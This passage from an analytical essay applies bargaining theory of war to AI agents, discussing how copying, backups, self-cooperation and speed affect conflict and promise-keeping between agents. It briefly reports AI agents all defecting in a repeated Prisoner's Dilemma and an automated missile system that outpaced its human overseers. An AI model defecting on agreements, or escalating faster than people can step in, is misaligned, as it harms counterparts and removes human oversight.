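People also hide information, break promises, refuse to compromise on principle and argue about procedure. Fearon wrote his explanations for states, and they apply to machines with little change. But some features of software make a difference, and the ability to copy it may be the most important.

A machine that can restore itself from a backup has less to lose in a fight. If each party in the first example lost 1 instead of 10 by fighting, the bargaining range would shrink from 50–70 to 59–61, and a small disagreement about fairness or who would win could prevent a deal. It is also unclear who has to keep a promise after the agent that made it has been copied. Anthropic notes that an agent can be "forked or repurposed at will", so the agent that others meet later may have no record of an earlier truce. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent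 a unique identifier so that others could track its reputation.

Copies may also cooperate more easily. Some decision theorists argue that an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But similarity doesn't guarantee a good result, since Anthropic's agents all defected in a repeated version of the game.

Speed also has mixed effects. Two programs could consider thousands of possible deals before their owners had read one, which should help them find trades like the one between the hospital systems. But a conflict can escalate just as quickly, and a human arbiter can help only if there is time to step in. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to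 override it, and they trusted the system.
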